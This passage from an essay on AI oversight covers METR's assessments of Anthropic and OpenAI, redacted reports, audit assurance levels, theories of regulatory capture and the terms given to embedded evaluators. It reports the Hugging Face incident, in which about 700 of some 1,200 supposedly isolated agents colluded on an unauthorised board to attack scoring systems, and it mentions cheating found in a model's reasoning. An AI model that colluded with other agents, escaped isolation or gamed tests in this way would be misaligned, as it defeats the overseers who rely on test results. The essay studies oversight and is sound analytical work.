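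An evaluator's verdict can depend a good deal on what the developer tells it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR was open about this, but someone who reads only that an independent nonprofit examined the model could easily miss it.

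Critics can check more of a verdict when it comes with reasons. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how poorly calibrated answers to such surveys are. Readers can weigh those objections without seeing the responses. They can't tell what Anthropic's other evidence would have added, because much of it came from internal test suites and monitoring. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

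Few assessments of unreleased models fully achieve what METR calls evidence transparency, but some achieve part of it. In a March 2026 review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) listed its public evidence separately from evidence that Anthropic had shared in confidence, so readers can see how much they could look up themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, so readers know that the published argument is nearly complete.

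Reproducible results are the hardest to fake, but they often cover less than people want to know. Anyone with an account can run a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, on a released model, but only Anthropic can run it on a model it has kept to itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the newsletter writer thezvi notes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. He thinks that argument fails when the unreleased models are included. So the evidence that outsiders can best verify could lead them to the wrong conclusion.

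### Assurance levels

How much the public can check is separate from how much the auditor knows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how confident an auditor can justifiably be about a developer's safety and security claims.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Such an audit could support a claim like "this model, tested in this way, did not give useful help with a cyberattack", but not the claim that the company is managing its risks well.

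A claim about the company as a whole requires an audit at AAL-2 or higher, which uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. Depending on the audit's scope, the auditor may need to interview staff and examine training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of how managers made safety decisions. The audit should also cover unreleased models that the company uses internally, since these can also cause harm, as in the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

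At AAL-3 and AAL-4 the auditor assumes even less. The auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about something important only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues consider neither level technically or organisationally feasible yet and call for research and pilots. Every assessment that evaluators now publish therefore assumes that the developer gave them genuine records, even where nobody has particular reason to doubt it.

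A higher assurance level does not by itself move the public up the ladder of checkability. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish summarised or redacted reports, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text. An audit could therefore reach AAL-2 while the public sees little more than the verdict. They justify this by saying that many details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. Confidentiality is the better reason, because plenty of experts outside the companies and their auditors could interpret the evidence if they were allowed to see it.

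The paper also recommends that audit findings expire. An auditor would state the assumptions behind a conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse once those assumptions no longer held. AI developers change their systems so often that a report can be out of date within weeks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most revealing test of these ideas so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR asked whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much AI contributed to any speedup, and whether anything was likely to slow progress. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

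The work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR described its access as unprecedented. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, it received benchmark scores for internal models, historical data on training efficiency, figures on computing power and headcount, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed to be the company's best-informed people on the subject, met its team frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis. Their involvement surely helped METR understand the material, but it also meant that METR learned about the subject partly from the people whose work it was assessing.

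The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a small number of cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked only from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The depth of access resembles AAL-2 in Brundage and colleagues' terms, but METR used it to examine one question rather than the company's risks as a whole.

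METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though not everyone on the team agreed. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The most precise evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made about two years of progress, by its earlier standard, in one year. The company's own figure, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, had been 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to its inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not released. Readers know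 some of these models only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them under those names, with training runs that ended between July and October.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty in the result. Brinsa explains that it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The analysis also needs an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. That range runs from Anthropic having hardly accelerated to it making almost three years' progress in one year. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

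The benchmark data is therefore not enough on its own, and METR needed other evidence to arrive at "about twice". Some of that evidence is public but weak. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR reasonably gave this little weight, since staff put little effort into their votes and a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish. METR was confident that a faster increase in training computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration in October to AI, but called this estimate subjective and very uncertain.

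The estimates may overstate or understate progress. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later gain. The index also favours tasks that are easy to grade, and improvement on those may not carry over to open-ended research. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and further automation could accelerate progress further. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more detail.

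### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published version, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR says it was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts included the detailed description of the data METR had seen and, according to thezvi, METR's analysis of the obstacles to further progress.

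METR acknowledged that the report does not achieve evidence transparency and that readers have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa). On the ladder of checkability, the public has a verdict with some of the reasons. Anyone can examine the benchmark argument, but the report leaves out most of the evidence that persuaded METR to choose a figure near two from a range that begins at 1.1.

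METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. This is a reason to let more specialists see the evidence. A second team adds little when the data have only one plausible interpretation, but here another competent team might have reached a different answer.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day of publication (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.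 He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still assessing it.

The roadmap argument is a serious one, but it justifies removing methods more than results. If one training method accounts for much of the acceleration, publishing it could spread the acceleration to every competitor. A competitor would learn less from a number showing how fast some part of the process has improved than from an explanation of how Anthropic improved it, although the number might still help it decide where to look. The commercial argument would justify almost any cut, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Readers cannot tell which of the two reasons explains a particular cut.

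### The public and private versions of the August report

METR also read both the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and a more detailed private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had greatly increased research speed, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, who describes the comparison, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

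If the true figure was 1.97, the public sentence was accurate, since research was not yet twice as fast. But readers would naturally take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the company was some distance from two and fairly sure of it, and the private version supports neither impression. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Only someone who was allowed to read both versions could have detected the understatement.

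The difference also affected how Anthropic's rule was applied. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a comment quoted by thezvi that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed. Her comment was about November, when newer models were in use, so it does not show that Anthropic was wrong in August.

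McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic would publish a report in the coming weeks on the speed of progress inside the company, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report would be Anthropic's own account, but it could still make the company easier to check. If Anthropic states plainly whether it has crossed the threshold, and which figures it based that on, METR can compare the statement with what it saw.

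The number of redactions in a review is a poor measure of a company's openness, because reviewers who see little confidential evidence give the company little to remove. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), carried out for METR in October, covered another part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, and redacted nothing. But the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight.

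### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

On 26 August METR published a brief independent investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. For some purposes, a single event like this is easier to check than a rate of progress. The attack reached another company's systems, so OpenAI was not the only party with evidence of it and, according to California, was not the first to notice it. Outsiders have no comparable evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research, because a faster experiment leaves no trace on anyone else's computers.

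METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. These are factual findings, and another investigator with the same records could check the counts.

METR's account of the motive is harder to confirm. It judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test would be scored, and were less interested in stealing the answers. The obvious evidence for this is what the agents wrote as they worked, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what drives its behaviour. A second investigator could read the same messages and disagree.

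Reading 70,000 records at one minute each would take one person almost 1,170 hours, or about 29 working weeks, so investigators who have to report quickly must read a sample or have software read for them. METR had already used AI for this in its GPT-5 evaluation, and reported that an AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating. An AI reviewer can find far more than a few people reading by hand. But when it finds nothing, people have to trust that it would have recognised a problem, and it may share the blind spots of the AI agents it is checking. Publishing the search instructions and having people reread a random sample of the records would make such reviews much easier to assess.

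METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. It did not investigate OpenAI's decisions, such as why the company ran the test with the safeguards it had, or whether anyone ignored earlier warnings and, if so, who. California's lawsuit depends on questions of that kind. The public can also learn little from an investigation of one attack about the dozens of other occasions on which OpenAI says it lost control of its agents.

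### If the full evidence cannot be published

Some evidence about frontier AI should stay confidential. A detailed account of how an agent broke out of a test could help someone repeat the attack, and few developers would show evaluators their training methods if the details were automatically published. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and METR accepted it in practice by agreeing to the redaction right. But confidentiality doesn't require the public to trust a single evaluator.

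Developers could give confidential access to several overseers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. A regulator, a second evaluator and a legislative committee could read the full version of METR's report in the same way. thezvi argues that Congress should obtain it by subpoena. People who distrust METR might trust a body with different interests, and two teams that disagreed could say so without revealing why. But each extra reader is another possible leak, and overseers who all receive the same data from the developer will all miss whatever is absent from it, so their agreement would show that METR had read the evidence sensibly but not that the evidence was complete.

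Evaluators can also publish descriptions of what a developer removed. METR did this for Anthropic with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The method works well when the gaps are small, as in the Frontier Risk Report. It works less well when most of the important evidence is missing, and METR found that some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers also learn from a description that evidence exists, but may not learn whether it raised or lowered the evaluator's estimate. Evaluators could negotiate for the right to say which, and this would reveal very little about methods.

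A developer's decision is easier to check if the evaluator can judge the redactions as well as the evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without its redactions. An evaluator who sees both can say whether the public version gives a fair impression of the full one, and the August report shows why someone should check this.

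Some redactions could expire. A training method that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in two years. California's five-year rule for verifiers' redacted filings under SB 813 already preserves the full text, but it does not require anyone to publish it when the five years end. Delayed publication would come too late to influence the original decision, but it would give evaluators and developers a reason to be careful, because readers would eventually find out who had been right.

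Cryptography can show whether anyone has changed the records in the meantime. A developer can publish a document's fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, without disclosing the contents. Anyone who later obtains the document can recompute the code, which comes out differently if a single letter has changed. If Anthropic had published a fingerprint of its private August report, a court that obtained the report years later could confirm that it was the same document. Zero-knowledge proofs, a more advanced method, let a company prove that it performed a calculation correctly on data it keeps secret. Anthropic could in principle use one to prove that its benchmark scores, analysed in a stated way, give a ratio of 1.9.

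Neither method would prove that the scores were accurate when Anthropic recorded them, or that it had included every model. These gaps are serious because the choice of models was one of the things that changed METR's estimate. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share, but outsiders would need grounds to trust the system and whoever set it up. Outsiders can know that a record is complete only if one of them is present while the company is making it. McCandlish drew a similar lesson from METR's work. He wrote that the work, though separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluators, showed why having them was a good idea, since reviewers with more access get a clearer picture.

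## What capture is and how to recognise it

Working closely with a developer gives embedded evaluators a clearer picture of it, but may also lead them to see things as the developer does. Critics who worry about this usually call it capture. In the study of regulation, capture occurs when a particular interest repeatedly diverts oversight from serving the public to serving itself. That interest is usually the regulated company, but a union or campaign group can also capture an overseer.

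### From Stigler to a stricter definition

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it, contrary to the common view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. The state can give it money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and enforce fixed prices.

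Stigler's examples included trucking. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so did not compete with trains, but only 7,000 if it served two or more. Across the country, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where longer railway journeys made trucks less of a threat to the railways.

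The public loses more from such rules than the industry gains, so informed voters would reject many of them if they could vote on each one. They can't, and they also struggle to organise. ProMarket (2021) traces this second point to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a small group of producers organises more easily than scattered consumers. Frontier AI fits this pattern well because a handful of developers face a large, scattered public.

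Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. He also claimed too much. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket puts this first among the article's weaknesses, with its most famous line, about industries acquiring regulation, as the main example.

His method was also a problem, because he proposed to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that an industry may gain by coincidence, through a regulator's mistake, or from a rule that also serves the public. They accept a claim of capture only if it meets three conditions. Policy must have moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's, it must have done so consistently or repeatedly, and the industry must have intended the shift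 and done enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This standard excludes some famous evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' views. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested observer expected capture.

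Carpenter and Moss also think capture comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. Under weak capture, an industry reduces the benefits of regulation but some remain. Finding that a developer has some influence over an evaluator is therefore not enough reason to stop the evaluations. Stigler described industries that mostly wanted rules to keep competitors out, but companies can also weaken rules or their enforcement to save money. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and a slanted safety report would usually be an example.

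### Objections to the conditions

The public interest is the hardest of these to establish, because people disagree about what it is. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, observes in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that the political left finds capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, while the right finds it in strict laws that burden small businesses and new competitors. Opinions on AI are also divided. In 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) heard 14 goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but experts also named innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment. A lenient regulator could therefore look captured to someone who puts safety first but not to someone who puts innovation first.

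Carpenter and Moss leave the question open, but they ask anyone who alleges capture to state a definition of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and, if challenged, the courts have upheld. This gives both sides the same standard, but interest groups can influence statutes too. For example, after the cuts to SB 53, an official who enforces the Act faithfully is enforcing a compromise with the bill's opponents.

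Critics can judge evaluators by a narrower standard. If METR's task is to say how fast Anthropic's research is going, they can check whether its report fits the evidence without first agreeing on how fast research should go. The dispute returns when an evaluator has to decide which risks to study or whether a risk is acceptable.

A disaster does not by itself show that regulators were captured, either. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) examines the American bank regulators who loosened rules before the crash of 2008. He writes that bad outcomes do not prove bad policy, because a reasonable bet can lose, and that the regulators had a plausible argument that freer markets would make credit cheaper. He doubts that the crash was just bad luck, but concedes that one can't label all of the deregulation contrary to the public interest.

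Requiring that departures be repeated keeps critics from calling a single bad decision capture. Coglianese asks in The Regulatory Review whether one slightly weakened rule or one skipped inspection would be enough, and finds no accepted way of counting. This is a particular problem with evaluators, who may publish only a few reports a year. One slanted report before the release of a dangerous model could do enormous harm without being part of a pattern. Such a report may not count as capture, though it might count as corruption or negligence.

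To show that the industry caused the shift, we have to know what the regulator would have done otherwise. Coglianese notes that we can observe lobbying but not influence directly. Whether the industry benefited also depends on what we compare the outcome with. Companies that persuade a regulator to impose billions of dollars in costs instead of tens of billions are better off than if they had said nothing, but worse off than with no regulation.

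Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent may make them miss real cases of capture, but they defend the requirement, arguing that false diagnoses are far more common at present. The closest they come to a proven American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, according to Stigler, allowed no new trunk airlines between its creation in 1938 and 1971. Even there, they say, the airlines' role is hard to prove. Their standard is suitable for scholars, but a legislature deciding how to protect evaluators from pressure should not wait for that much proof.

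### Error, scarcity, agreement and lobbying

Suppose an evaluator spends two months in a developer's offices, makes friends there, and correctly reports that a model poses little risk. The developer has not captured the evaluator, because a hostile evaluator with the same evidence would have reached the same conclusion. But readers don't yet know that the report is correct. The friendships give them a reason to want to see the evidence, and might make the evaluator slower to notice a danger next time.

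Capture is harder to recognise when a regulator adopts an industry standard because no other exists. The regulator may have had no choice, and a standard written by engineers who know the systems may be good. But the companies that wrote it may also have turned their existing practices into law, which requires no change from them and burdens competitors that work differently. It helps to know why there was no alternative. If the regulator lacked the staff to write one, the problem looks like a shortage of resources rather than capture, unless the companies had lobbied to keep its budget small. Wei and colleagues count an underfunded agency among the possible results of capture.

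Ignorance can produce the same result as capture. One expert told Wei and colleagues that Facebook's platform had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements, and that such violations had sometimes gone on for about ten years "because the enforcement community didn't understand what was happening". Facebook benefited, but on this account nobody had to influence the enforcers. The distinction matters because more contact with companies may help regulators who don't understand the technology, but may make things worse if the companies already have too much influence over them.

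Ordinary lobbying is also different from capture. A developer benefits the public when it uses an accurate study to persuade a regulator to drop a useless rule. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, especially in AI, where regulators need the companies' technical knowledge.

### The channels of capture

Money is the most familiar channel of capture, and it includes campaign donations, gifts and fees as well as bribes. Before 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator, seemed to attract fee-paying institutions by promising lax supervision, according to Kwak. It let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital infusion so that the bank looked sounder than it was. Outside evaluators can face similar temptations because their funding and contracts often depend on developers.

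The prospect of a future job can influence regulators more effectively than a bribe. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) use a formal model to explain why in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*. When a company publicly hires lenient regulators, those still in office can see that it rewards leniency, while a secret payment gives them no such assurance. But companies also hire officials for their contacts and knowledge. Two experts independently mentioned to Wei and colleagues Cédric O, a senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, who later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision exempting it from requirements in the EU AI Act. Nothing in that description suggests that he was lenient in office in exchange for the position.

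Developers can also control information by withholding an awkward result, publicising favourable ones, or sending more documents than an overseer can read. A subtler method is agenda-setting, or influencing which questions people think are worth asking. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have far more data than anyone they argue with.

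Threats can work even on overseers who would rather serve the public. A company can threaten a lawsuit or political retaliation, and *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) covers such coercion in its review of economists' models. Wei and colleagues left private threats out of their discussion because they considered them less relevant to the United States. That may be right for members of Congress, but an evaluator invited by a developer is more exposed, because it knows the developer need not invite it back, even if nobody says so.

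### Cultural capture

Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and social circles instead of payment or threat. Kwak argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they look up to, and people they know socially. A regulator under this influence may sincerely believe that she is serving the public.

The psychological evidence comes mostly from experiments outside regulation. In one study that Kwak describes, participants gave more money to members of their own group than to outsiders, even though the groups were arbitrary. In a Swiss army training programme, officers trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than those of other platoons. In another experiment, people offered more money to players labelled "stars" based on a trivia quiz. These effects are real but small in scale, and none of the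 experiments involved professionals whose job was to find fault.

Kwak also gives an example from banking. In 2010 a team setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, but they worked for the bank's existing regulator, which kept staff on the premises. Embedded evaluators will work on site in much the same way. The story is evidence of how one examiner spoke, but it doesn't establish whether the bank got easier treatment.

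A strong professional identity can also protect an overseer from capture. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they want to protect the environment. People who become AI evaluators because they fear dangerous AI may be protected in the same way, though less so if the developer's staff share that fear and belong to the same social circles.

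The main difficulty with cultural capture is proving it. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and that data on regulators' social lives are hard to find. Carpenter and Moss apply the same tests to cultural capture as to any other kind, which means showing that companies set out to shape regulators' outlook for their own benefit. Much of what Kwak describes would fail that test, because friendships form in a shared office whether or not anyone plans them. Kwak replies that rules designed only to prevent bribery don't address the other influences. His argument is the better one for designing oversight, because a report slanted by friendship misleads the public as badly as one slanted by money.

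### What experts said about AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed the experts in January and February 2024. Most did not think that companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One of the three doubted this because AI developers had not yet made their technology a commercial success, which is no longer true.

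The table gives the number of interviews in which experts identified a channel as important.

| Channel | What the industry does | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frames the problem and the questions in its favour | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies and meets policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influences researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds or selects what policymakers see | 9 |
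| Cultural capture through status | Benefits from the prestige of its experts and executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influences journalists, who then influence policymakers | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Gives money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delays or disrupts official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Sends more material than officials can assess | 1 |

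The counts show which channels experts had in mind, but not how often companies use them or how well they work. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels before asking which mattered, which may have influenced the answers. The researchers chose people partly by convenience and approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Only two interviewees came from government, one of them a former official. Wei and colleagues argue that small samples can be enough in qualitative research. That is a fair defence of the list of channels but not of their ranking, so the difference between 15 and 13 deserves little weight.

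The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the European Union had enforced any rules for general-purpose AI, and they were mostly about lawmakers. No expert suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as the bank regulators Kwak describes did with banks, but there were hardly any AI regulators in early 2024.

### When a slanted report pays

A simple inequality shows why a developer might or might not try to buy a favourable report. It is a simplification and leaves out a great deal. Suppose the developer gains B from a slanted report. The overseer loses L if someone exposes the slant, which happens with probability p, so the overseer will want at least pL in return. Favours have to stay hidden, and hiding them is wasteful, so delivering one unit of value costs the developer 1 + k units. Capture pays when

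B > (1 + k)pL

Suppose the developer gains 100 from capture (B), the overseer loses 200 if exposed (L), and the developer must spend an extra 0.5 for each unit of compensation the overseer receives (k). If the chance of exposure (p) is 0.25, the overseer's expected loss is 50 and the developer must spend 75 to make up for it. This is less than the 100 it gains, so capture is profitable. If the chance rises to 0.4, the expected loss is 80 and the developer must spend 120, so capture is unprofitable. The developer breaks even when p is one third.

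Checkability raises p. If a developer can remove most of the evidence from a published report, readers are unlikely to notice a slant. If p were 0.05, the developer in this example would need to spend only 15. A second evaluator who reads the full evidence could raise p considerably, even if the public never sees any of it. But p is multiplied by L, so the risk of exposure deters only an overseer that has something to lose. Accountability creates that potential loss, and without it an overseer could slant even a perfectly checkable report at no risk.

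Formal models of capture contain similar quantities. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) compares two mandates for a regulator and finds that the choice between them depends on how wasteful collusion is and how effective watchdogs are, which roughly correspond to k and p. Their later article, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991), concludes that institutions should respond to the possibility of capture by reducing interest groups' stakes in regulation, which here means lowering B. SB 813 does this to some extent by limiting what a favourable audit is worth in court.

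The most important omission is cultural capture. An overseer who sincerely believes the slanted report doesn't want payment for it or fear exposure, so the right side of the inequality falls almost to zero. Greater checkability still helps because outsiders can correct the report, but it no longer deters the overseer from writing one.

The model also omits threats. If the developer can credibly threaten an honest overseer with a loss of 50, then at p = 0.4 it has to make up only the remaining 30 of the expected loss. Doing so costs the developer 45, which makes capture profitable again. Exposure may also cost the developer its gain. The left side then becomes (1 − p)B, which is 75 at p = 0.25, so the developer in the first example would only break even. Some overseers will not slant a report whatever they are offered.

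### Signs of capture

Researchers have no agreed list of red flags for capture, as Carpenter writes in ProMarket. Some patterns justify a closer look, but each has innocent explanations.

An evaluator whose findings always match the company's may be captured, but agreement over a few reports is weak evidence of this. Suppose the company is right four times out of five, and an honest evaluator always notices when it is wrong. Five reports in a row would all agree with the company about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and twenty in a row about 1 per cent of the time. An evaluator might need many years to write twenty comparable reports on one developer. A serious disagreement is more informative, such as METR's statement that Anthropic's public report understated its acceleration. Minor disagreements are less informative, because an evaluator can use them to look independent.

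A softened draft is ambiguous evidence of capture, because companies often correct real mistakes and a careful evaluator will withdraw a claim it can't support. It is more worrying if the conclusion changed while the evidence stayed the same, or if every correction over several reports made the risk sound smaller. Outsiders can check for these patterns only if the evaluator keeps its drafts and lets someone else compare them.

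Dropped lines of inquiry are harder to detect, since a final report need not mention them. An evaluator can publish its plan before it starts, so that readers can ask what became of each question. It may have dropped a question for legitimate reasons, such as running out of time or learning from early results that the question was not worth pursuing. The plan will also omit any questions that the evaluator never proposed because it expected the developer to refuse.

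Staff moves between regulators and industry are the easiest sign of capture to count, because people usually make new jobs public. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in several industry-friendly decisions and took a senior position at a regulated company just over a year later. They call capture plausible in such a case, but far from proven. Few people understand frontier models, so some movement between developers and evaluators is unavoidable.

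It would be more useful to compare the reports of evaluators who later joined a developer with those of colleagues who didn't. If those who joined had written gentler reports about similar models, some of them may have been hoping for a job. But evaluators who already admired the developer might both judge it more kindly and be keener to work there, without any bargain.

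## How outside evaluators depend on the companies they examine

Even an evaluator who does not want to work for a developer depends on it for access to its offices and systems, permission to publish confidential information, and contact with the employees who know where the problems are. The developer often also pays for the work or supplies the computing power. It can withhold any of these without bribing or threatening the evaluator.

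### Getting in

Until recently, evaluators did most of their work from outside. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it accessed the model over the internet and relied partly on OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent two days in OpenAI's offices and were invited back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The agents involved in the attack had written far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had other AI agents do much of the reading, though they considered those agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's.

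On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow and give outsiders "employee-like access". Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had admitted a team from METR. OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November, the day California sued it.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. Those in the third also get access like an employee's. OpenAI has no tiers and negotiated separate terms with each group. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms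 in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's announcement and Apollo's terms. A dash in the table marks a term that neither these accounts nor the others cited below mention.

| Engagement | Length and team | What the evaluator may see | Contact with employees | Publication |
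|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | – | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | – | Needs Anthropic's approval |
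| Accenture's AI business, Faculty, at Anthropic | – | Early stage; to include model evaluations and adversarial testing | – | More limited than METR's rights |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Code, training data, training records and intermediate versions, for agreed models, periods and questions | Employees whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
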